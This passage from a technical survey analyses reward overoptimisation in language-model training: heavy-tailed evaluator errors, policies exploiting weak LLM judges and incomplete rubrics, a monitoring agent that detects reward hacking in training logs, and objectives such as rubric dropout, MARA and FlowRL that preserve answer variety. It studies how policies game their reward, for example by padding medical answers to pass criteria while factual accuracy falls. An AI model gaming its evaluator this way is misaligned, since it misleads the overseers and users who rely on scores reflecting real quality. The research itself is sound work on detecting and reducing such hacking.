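The same curve appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy can safely move for a given number of human comparisons, which the original law left open.

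### When a KL penalty fails to help

Some kinds of error never make quality fall. If the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score brings an expected

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The decline in their experiments means that real errors have some other structure.

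*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers evaluator errors with a heavy tail, where the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose the evaluator overrates an answer by more than $t$ points with probability $1/t^2$. One answer in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average score by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.08. If it instead uses answers overrated by more than a million points, it needs to give them only once in 100,000 samples for the same gain, and the divergence is about 0.00015. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes.

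Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If errors are instead light-tailed, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, gaining the 10 points in the example requires a divergence of about 10 with either threshold. When light-tailed errors are independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed and has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

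Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03 points.

LLM judges and rubrics usually give scores between 0 and 1, which rules out this particular failure because no error can exceed 1. Ordinary overoptimisation can still occur. In the example of the empty reply, an error of 0.2 was enough to make that reply dominate the policy's output when $\beta$ was small. The light-tailed guarantee also requires errors to be independent of quality, which is unlikely for real errors.

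### Training against a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked overoptimisation on each criterion in rubric-based training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rewarded one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rewarded another, with all other training settings the same. A panel of three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers but had no influence on training.

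Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge passed now but had failed at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{k \in R_t} w_k}{\sum_{k \in C_t} w_k}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria newly credited at checkpoint $t$ across all test prompts, $R_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. If the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 50%. The measure is cautious because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member agrees with the training judge.

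| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the credit the weak judge gave late in training was undeserved, though the policy still improved overall. In medicine, its reward from the reference panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak judge's scores kept rising. Its HealthBench score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, whereas the policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak judge.

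Some of that rise may come from how the rate is calculated. A criterion counts as newly credited if the policy meets it, misses it, then meets it again, and such fluctuations make up a larger share of the new credit once real improvement slows.

Language models sorted the 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge passed an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

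### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

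In ratings made without a rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts a good medical answer should mention than to list every way it could mislead. A policy can therefore raise its rubric score by adding material, even if some of it is false.

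The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This probably increased their preference for the original model. The effect also depends on the questions, since the same policy lost only 0.24 points of overall quality on HealthBench prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent the loss, so the evidence for their explanation is correlational.

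A stronger training judge more than halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science. Even so, the science policy beat the original model in only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

### Better judges and better rubrics

Most repairs aim to make the evaluator more accurate, which can also preserve variety by removing an error the policy would otherwise converge on. If the judge in the earlier example scored the empty reply 0, the best policy would keep the reasonable answers in their original proportions. But even an accurate evaluator can concentrate the policy on one answer if it scores several good answers slightly differently.

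Using a stronger judge is the simplest repair, and it kept exploitation low and steady in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The main obstacle is cost, because the judge has to grade every sampled answer. Yang and colleagues put the price of their stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini and used it only for periodic checks.

To correct a judge's mistakes, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answer openings, cut off before any substance and labelled as wrong, to a training set of 160,000 graded answers. A judge with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on the combined data, accepted almost none of the empty replies in their tests. Its agreement with human graders stayed high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the same tests, larger judges were not always less prone to these errors, and neither asking the judge to reason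 first nor taking a majority of its votes reliably prevented them. The repair covers only a known kind of error, and training a policy against the judge may reveal others.

Developers can also test a rubric before using it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one language model write poor answers that met every criterion, a second confirm the defect, and a third revise the criteria to catch it. They repeated this for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. The researchers regard this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The gains concern the quality of answers, not their variety.

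### Combining several evaluators

If different evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this idea to reward models. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the 2023 paper included two cautious ways of combining scores: lowering an answer's reward when the models disagree about it, and using the lowest score any of them gives.

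In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds outperformed a single reward model. Some forms of reward hacking still persisted because all the members made similar errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors cost. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean score is only as reliable as that of

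$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation can raise this above 2. When the ensemble picks the best of several answers, the part of Afrin and Shihab's limit on overrating that depends on the judges' errors shrinks with the square root of $J_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Five independent judges would reduce it by 55%, but five judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it by only 23%.

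Agreement among the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If five judges all overrate long answers by one point, their scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of some answers. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel might likewise all be wrong in the same way, although the panel's unanimous rejections matched those of human experts fairly well in a separate test.

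These studies concern quality, so the effect of ensembles on variety is uncertain. Lowering rewards when judges disagree could even reduce variety if they disagree most about unusual answers.

### Detecting the turning point

Developers could avoid much of the damage by stopping when real quality peaks, but the training score gives no sign of that peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample 10 answers to each prompt. They then compute how probable the same policy finds those answers without the rubric:

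$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\big]$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the average log probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and a value near zero means the policy already tends to write what it would write if it had the rubric. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped moving toward zero partway through training, although the judge's scores kept rising. Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's reward did.

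The benefit was modest. For medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point gave a panel reward at most 0.13 percentage points below the highest, while stopping at the highest training score gave one 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The gap also cannot detect a bad rubric. Under the strong judge it kept closing until the end of training, even in the medical run whose answers the panel ranked below the original model's when judging without the rubric. Stopping early would probably also preserve some variety by limiting the drift towards answers that were more likely at the start, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure this.

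Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its best version found the onset in all six runs where hacking had occurred, with an average error of 20 steps, most of it from a single run. Two simpler monitors that examined each training step separately missed three of the six. A habit such as self-praise may look suspicious only once it has spread across many answers. The agent reports such habits but does not correct them. Wang and colleagues tested it only on runs with one planted error each.

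### Rubric dropout

Rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues propose, makes it harder for the policy to rely on any one criterion. At each training step, the method removes a random part of each rubric, always keeping at least three criteria, and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the method keeps criterion $j$ and 0 if it drops it. The method scores all answers in a GRPO group on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

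Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the models on prompts outside the training data, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest model, with eight billion weights. "Undeserved" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed but the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical score | Medical undeserved | Science score | Science undeserved |
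|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Peak scores during training were similar with and without dropout, so dropout helped mainly by slowing the later decline. On science prompts, the ordinary policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the policy with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4, about a quarter less. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended the runs to two full passes through the data. On medical prompts, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and 50% dropout did not help the smallest model.

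A calculation in the paper suggests why dropout slows the exploitation of single criteria. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies an answer's expected advantage by $1-f$ and adds noise with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\, \delta_j^2$$

where $\delta_j$ is the answer's lead over the group average on criterion $j$. Suppose one answer leads by 1 on a single criterion of weight 4, and another leads by 1 on four criteria of weight 1. With the full rubric, their total leads are equal. At $f = 0.5$, the noise has a variance of 4 for the first answer and only 1 for the second, so training reinforces the broad improvement more steadily. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

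Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block dropout drops similarly worded criteria together, which raised the largest model's scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group lowered the medical score to 27.0, below the result of ordinary training.

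Yang and colleagues also measured the policy's entropy, which gives some evidence about variety. Between steps 300 and 600 on science prompts, entropy averaged 0.295 in the ordinary run, 0.347 with dropout and 0.356 with block dropout. The order was the same in the medical runs, but the differences were smaller. Late in ordinary training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. The dropout policies did not converge on a single template like this.

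Higher entropy could still come from different wordings of the same content, and nearly every result comes from a single training run per setting. Dropout also leaves the average incentive almost unchanged. It makes a shared template a less reliable source of reward, but it doesn't reward the policy for keeping several good answers to the same prompt.

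## Changing the objective so that several good answers keep their probability

Better judges and rubric dropout change the score, but training still maximises its average. Other methods change the objective, so that the best policy is a different distribution. The four answers from the earlier example illustrate the best policy under each objective. The reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 30%, 5% and 15%, and only D is bad.

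### A stronger penalty or an entropy bonus

The simplest change is to raise the KL coefficient $\beta$, which weakens the effect of every difference in score. If answers A, B, C and D score 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the best policy at $\beta = 0.02$ gives B 98.8% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$ it gives A 53% of the time, B 39%, C 5% and D 3%. A and C regain probability, but so does D, the bad answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports the same trade-off in simulations, where a strong penalty covered the high-scoring answers better but left more probability on low-scoring ones. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty for their summarisation models, both variety and quality fell.

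An entropy bonus with coefficient $\eta$, used without a KL penalty, makes the best policy

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

The reference model no longer affects the result, so answers with tied scores become equally likely. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and $\eta = 0.1$, A, B and C each get a probability of one third and D gets 0.0015%. Small gaps in score still affect the probabilities as much as before.

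The main weakness of this target, which an example with one bad answer doesn't show, is that bad answers can get nearly all the probability when they vastly outnumber good ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Suppose that one sequence in $10^{30}$ is a good answer with a score of 1 and the rest score 0. At $\eta = 0.1$, each good answer is 22,000 times as likely as each piece of gibberish, but all the good answers together still get only about $2 \times 10^{-26}$ of the probability. They get more than half only if $\eta$ is below about 0.014, and longer texts require an even smaller $\eta$. Real training starts from a fluent model and never gets near this optimum, but the bonus still pushes the model toward it.

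*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents QEMPO, a method that looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average score is at least that of the ordinary KL-penalised policy. The ordinary policy meets this condition itself, so the solution has at least as much entropy. The solution has the form $e^{\lambda r}/Z$, the same form that an entropy bonus with $\eta = 1/\lambda$ gives. In runs on mathematics problems, entropy sometimes rose too far and the reward fell sharply, because the policy could lower its loss on wrong answers by becoming more random. Pan and colleagues stabilised training by applying the entropy term only to correct answers, which requires a way to tell which answers are correct. The resulting policies solved about as many problems as the ordinary one on the first attempt,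 and more when they had up to 100 attempts.

Pan and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, which few of these studies do. They trained four models with one to eight billion weights on preference pairs, using a loss similar to DPO's, and sampled 16 answers to each question in MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. They measured variety as an average of the variety in wording, meaning and sentence structure. Ordinary training scored 37 to 42 on this measure, and QEMPO scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher. GPT-4o rated QEMPO's answers as equally good or slightly better.

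A version that also limits the KL divergence was less reliable. On Llama-3.1-8B it increased variety, but quality fell from 7.80 to 7.31 out of ten. Soft Preference Learning, a method by Slocum and colleagues, weights the two parts of the KL penalty (entropy and cross-entropy) separately and has the same family of optimal policies. In Pan and colleagues' test on the same model, it produced the least variety of any method and scored only 6.71 for quality. Because the two methods share this family, the difference in their results probably comes from the chosen weights and the training procedure.

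### Matching the spread of preferences

Xiao and colleagues derived a specific weight for the entropy bonus. Their target is a policy that gives answers in the proportions implied by a Bradley–Terry reward model:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

To find an objective with this solution, they added an unknown function $R(\pi)$ of an answer's probability to its score and maximised the average. The target is the best policy for every set of scores only if

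$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

The solution is $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that do not affect the best policy. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy, so preference matching amounts to an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no KL penalty. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the best policy gives that answer 60% of the time, regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

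With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, preference matching gives A, B and C 30% each and D 11%. A one-point gap means that 27% of people prefer D to A. Giving D some probability is reasonable if the choice is a matter of taste, but if D is a common mistake, the policy will make it 11% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require the match only on prompts that have no single correct answer, so someone has to identify those prompts. The method also needs scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. If it instead uses an LLM judge's grades from 0 to 1, a perfect answer can be at most 2.7 times as likely as a worthless one.

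Xiao and colleagues also encountered the gibberish problem when they applied the objective directly to OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Its perplexity on test texts was 2,344, compared with 7.24 after ordinary training. They then used a conditional version of the objective, restricted to texts that resemble natural language. With this version, the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences was 0.68 instead of 1.16 for OPT-1.3B, and 1.57 instead of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B. A lower divergence means closer agreement with the reward model, which may itself misrepresent how people's preferences divide.

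### Other divergences

Developers can keep a penalty for leaving the reference model but measure the distance differently. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues replaced the usual reverse KL with forward KL or with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

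Suppose the policy almost stops giving C and keeps the reference model's proportions among the other answers. The table shows the resulting divergence, which training multiplies by $\beta$.

| Divergence | C falls to one in a million | C falls to one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Forward KL | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only forward KL heavily penalizes the loss of answer C. Jensen–Shannon penalizes it less than reverse KL, the usual choice, so a heavy penalty for losing answers cannot explain Jensen–Shannon's good results. The source of the samples may matter more. Li and colleagues compute the divergence on answers from the initial model, so an answer that the policy has stopped giving still appears in the updates, which they call a rehearsal mechanism. Reverse KL is normally estimated from the policy's own samples, which no longer contain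 the lost answer.

Li and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and on writing SQL database queries. Their method beat GRPO both on first attempts and over several attempts, and it reduced the loss in multi-attempt success relative to the base model. But the initial model's samples also contain mistakes, and a forward-KL penalty keeps some probability on them. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D, and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under forward KL produces D 1.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.001% under reverse KL. C remains rare under both penalties.

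### Equal probability for every answer above a threshold

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) keeps the KL penalty and changes the scores of good answers so that they all end up equally likely. It needs a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as good, and an anchor $z$, which is the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. The new score is

$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau \\ r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } r(y) \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

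A good answer gets a bonus that exactly offsets its lower starting probability. When we put the new score into the formula for the best policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ cancels, so every good answer has the same weight, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$.

For A, B, C and D with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the anchor is A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the calculation is:

| Answer | Reference probability | Bonus | New score | Weight | Best policy |
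|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | $0.50\,e^{10}$ | 33.3% |
| B | 0.30 | $0.1 \log(0.50/0.30)$ | 1.051 | $0.50\,e^{10}$ | 33.3% |
| C | 0.05 | $0.1 \log(0.50/0.05)$ | 1.230 | $0.50\,e^{10}$ | 33.3% |
| D | 0.15 | none | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0005% |

A, B and C each get almost exactly a third of the probability only when $\beta$ is small, because D keeps its original weight. At $\beta = 1$, D still has 3.5% of the probability.

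MARA also ignores differences between scores above the threshold. With scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0 and $\tau = 0.8$, the three good answers again get a third each. This helps if the 0.1 gap is evaluator noise, but hurts if B really is better.

In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of samples, and the change takes only a couple of lines of code. On GX-Chen and colleagues' 1-or-2 task, where ordinary training nearly always collapsed onto one number, many runs with MARA ended close to an even split and still used the correct format.

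In a second test, GX-Chen and colleagues used a learned evaluator, training Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts against a reward model with four billion parameters. They compared MARA with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, and set MARA's threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores.

| | Base model | RLOO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the training reward model | 10.9 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
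| Score from another reward model | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Variety of wording (EAD) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Variety of meaning (embeddings) | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| Functionally distinct answers | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

Wording became more varied, and a reward model not used in training scored MARA's answers higher. But training reduced the variety of meaning, as measured by embeddings, and MARA did not restore it. The standard error of the last row is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version's gain is hard to explain by noise.

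The results for molecules are similar. On one drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 different molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a standard method. But MARA found fewer structurally distinct groups, 59 compared with 67.

MARA's target helps explain these results, because it equalises the probability of individual texts, not of the ideas they express. If one piece of advice has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, equal probability for each wording gives the first piece of advice 99% of the total. The bonus also grows as answers get longer or more unusual. Two 200-token answers whose log probabilities under the reference model differ by an average of only 0.25 per token differ by 50 in total. If an accepted answer is that far below the anchor, its bonus at $\beta = 0.1$ is 5 points, far more than it could earn through quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

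### Dividing the score by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling cancels the extra reinforcement of frequent answers by dividing an outcome's score by its probability:

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{p(o)}$$

Each update treats $p(o)$ as a fixed number. Otherwise it would cancel out of the average and leave nothing to maximise. In the simple model where each outcome has one adjustable number $z_i$, training then follows

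$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

and comes to rest when $p_i = r_i / \sum_k r_k$, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its score. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, A, B and C get a third each. With scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0, they get 32%, 36% and 32%. A small gap in score now has a small effect.

In GRPO, the method estimates $p(o)$ from the outcome's frequency in the group. Suppose five of eight samples are A, two are B and one is C, and all score 1. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from this group because the scores are equal. Inverse scaling raises them to 1.6 for each A, 4 for each B and 8 for C. The mean is 3, so A becomes less probable, and B and C become more probable. To keep rare outcomes from receiving very large scores, the method never divides by less than a minimum $\epsilon$.

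Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles for which every valid answer is known. The table gives the share of valid answers that each trained policy produced when sampled repeatedly.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a top view | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 10% | 11% | 61% |

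These are the largest gains in variety that any of these methods has shown on a direct count of valid answers, but they depend on the settings. On the causal task, groups of four recovered only 18%, barely more than GRPO. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, groups of 16 recovered 44%, groups of 32 recovered 26%, and groups of 64 recovered 42%. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, and the irregular pattern suggests that developers would have to tune the method for each task.

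On the drug-design task, inverse scaling found 1,580 molecules scoring above 0.85, while REINVENT found 418. But REINVENT found 1,614 such molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the test, so this result does not show that inverse scaling beats MARA.

The puzzles have discrete answers, so a program can tell when two samples match, but long texts are almost never identical. If each text counts as its own outcome, all eight samples in a group have a frequency of one eighth, and the method multiplies every score by eight. GRPO's normalisation cancels this change, so the method has no effect. To use it on advice or stories, developers need a rule for grouping answers. One rule might group "Tell her the truth today" with "Confess at once", while a finer rule that separates gentle confessions from blunt ones might not. The policy learns to spread its probability over whichever groups the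 rule defines.

Proportional targets also need scores with a meaningful zero. Adding ten points to every answer leaves a Bradley–Terry reward model's preference probabilities unchanged, but it would make the target probabilities under inverse scaling nearly equal, and negative scores have no valid target. Generous grades for mediocre outcomes can also leave little probability for excellent ones. If three excellent outcomes score 1 and a hundred mediocre ones score 0.5, the excellent ones together get less than 6% of the probability.

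### Matching a distribution of rewards

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, also aim to sample in proportion to reward. A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule step by step. A quantity $Z$ of flow enters at the start and divides at every choice, and training adjusts the division until the amount that reaches each finished object equals that object's reward. Since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, the condition for a language model is $Z\,\pi(y) = \text{reward}(y)$.

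Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted this idea to reasoning models. They set the reward to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\kappa r(y)}$ and minimised the squared mismatch between the logarithms of the two sides:

$$\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \kappa\, r(x,y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)^2$$

A small network learns $Z$ for each prompt. The mismatch is zero when $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\kappa r}$, which is the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty with $\beta = 1/\kappa$. Zhu and colleagues used $\kappa = 15$, equivalent to $\beta = 0.067$. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the target is again 59%, 35% and 6%, so C's probability does not improve. FlowRL changes how the policy is trained towards the target and how strong the penalty is, but it aims at the same kind of distribution.

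The version that Zhu and colleagues trained also divides the two log probabilities by the answer's length, to keep long answers from destabilising training. If all answers have $L$ tokens, this multiplies $\kappa$ by $L$. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the target corresponds to $\beta = 1/15{,}000$, where even a tiny difference in score determines which answer is favoured. This only removes wrong answers when the scores are right-or-wrong, but with graded scores from an LLM judge, it would concentrate the policy on the top-scoring answer if training reached that target.

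In the original FlowRL paper's tests, Qwen2.5-7B trained with FlowRL averaged 35.6% correct across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO. A model with 32 billion weights scored 48.4% with FlowRL, 38.3% with GRPO and 43.3% with PPO. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions to competition problems nearly twice as varied as those from PPO, the next most varied method. Other groups found less benefit. On HypoSpace, FlowRL recovered about as few answers as GRPO, as expected with a target that leaves rare answers at low probability.

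Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, examined where the gains come from. When they replaced the learned $\log Z$ with random numbers, average accuracy was 36.2%, no worse than before. This is because $\log Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and adding a constant to all the scores leaves the average update unchanged, apart from effects of length. But the learned network made training unstable. The gradient's size exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, while GRPO's gradients stayed small throughout. FlowRL failed to converge on two larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

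GFlowRL replaces the network with an average over the group and limits the mismatch of outlying answers. It trained stably on both large models and raised the 7B model's mathematics average to 40.9%. Without the limit on outliers, the average was 37.0%, so most of the improvement over FlowRL came from that limit. A language-model judge rated the variety of solutions on a five-point scale, giving GRPO 1.2, FlowRL 2.6 and GFlowRL 3.9. Liu and colleagues did not check these ratings against embeddings or a count of distinct methods.

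Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, adds a matching term to GRPO. For a group of $G$ sampled answers, it computes a target from the scores and compares it with the policy's relative preference for those answers:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{G} \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

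Here $\phi_i$ is the answer's average log probability per token. The best settings were a temperature $\alpha$ of 0.8 to 1.2 and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.3 to 0.7. For a group of answers A, B, C and D with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the target at $\alpha = 1$ is 30% for each good answer and 11% for D. The GRPO term lowers D's probability further.

DMPO's theoretical guarantee that a policy with no mismatch produces answers in proportion to $e^{r/\alpha}$ does not hold for texts of many tokens, because $q$ uses the average log probability per token. For example, if two equally good 200-token answers have averages of −0.5 and −0.6, the policy produces the first about 485 million times as often as the second. Yet $q$ is 52% and 48%, so the matching term treats them as almost balanced.

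The experiments used hard optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short route through many cities, which have many valid answers of different quality. On text puzzles, DMPO's solutions reached 43.9% of the quality of a standard solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO's. On visual puzzles, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. Training with the matching term alone gave 38.5% on the visual puzzles, so the gain needs both terms. On mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that FlowRL did better than GRPO. DMPO's policies had lower entropy than GRPO's, which Li and colleagues interpret as structured diversity. But without a count of different solutions, the evidence that DMPO improves search is stronger than the evidence that it widens the range of answers.

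### What developers have to choose in advance

The table shows each target applied to the four answers. It leaves out DMPO, whose target covers only one sampled group, and FlowRL's adjustments for length and group.

| Method | What developers must choose | A, B, C, D (%) with scores 1, 1, 1, 0 | A, B, C, D (%) with scores 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.1 | β | 59, 35, 6, 0 | 37, 60, 4, 0 |
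| Forward-KL penalty, β = 0.1 | β | 58, 35, 6, 1 | 34, 62, 3, 1 |
| Entropy bonus, η = 0.1 | η | 33, 33, 33, 0 | 21, 58, 21, 0 |
| Preference matching | which prompts are matters of taste | 30, 30, 30, 11 | 28, 31, 28, 12 |
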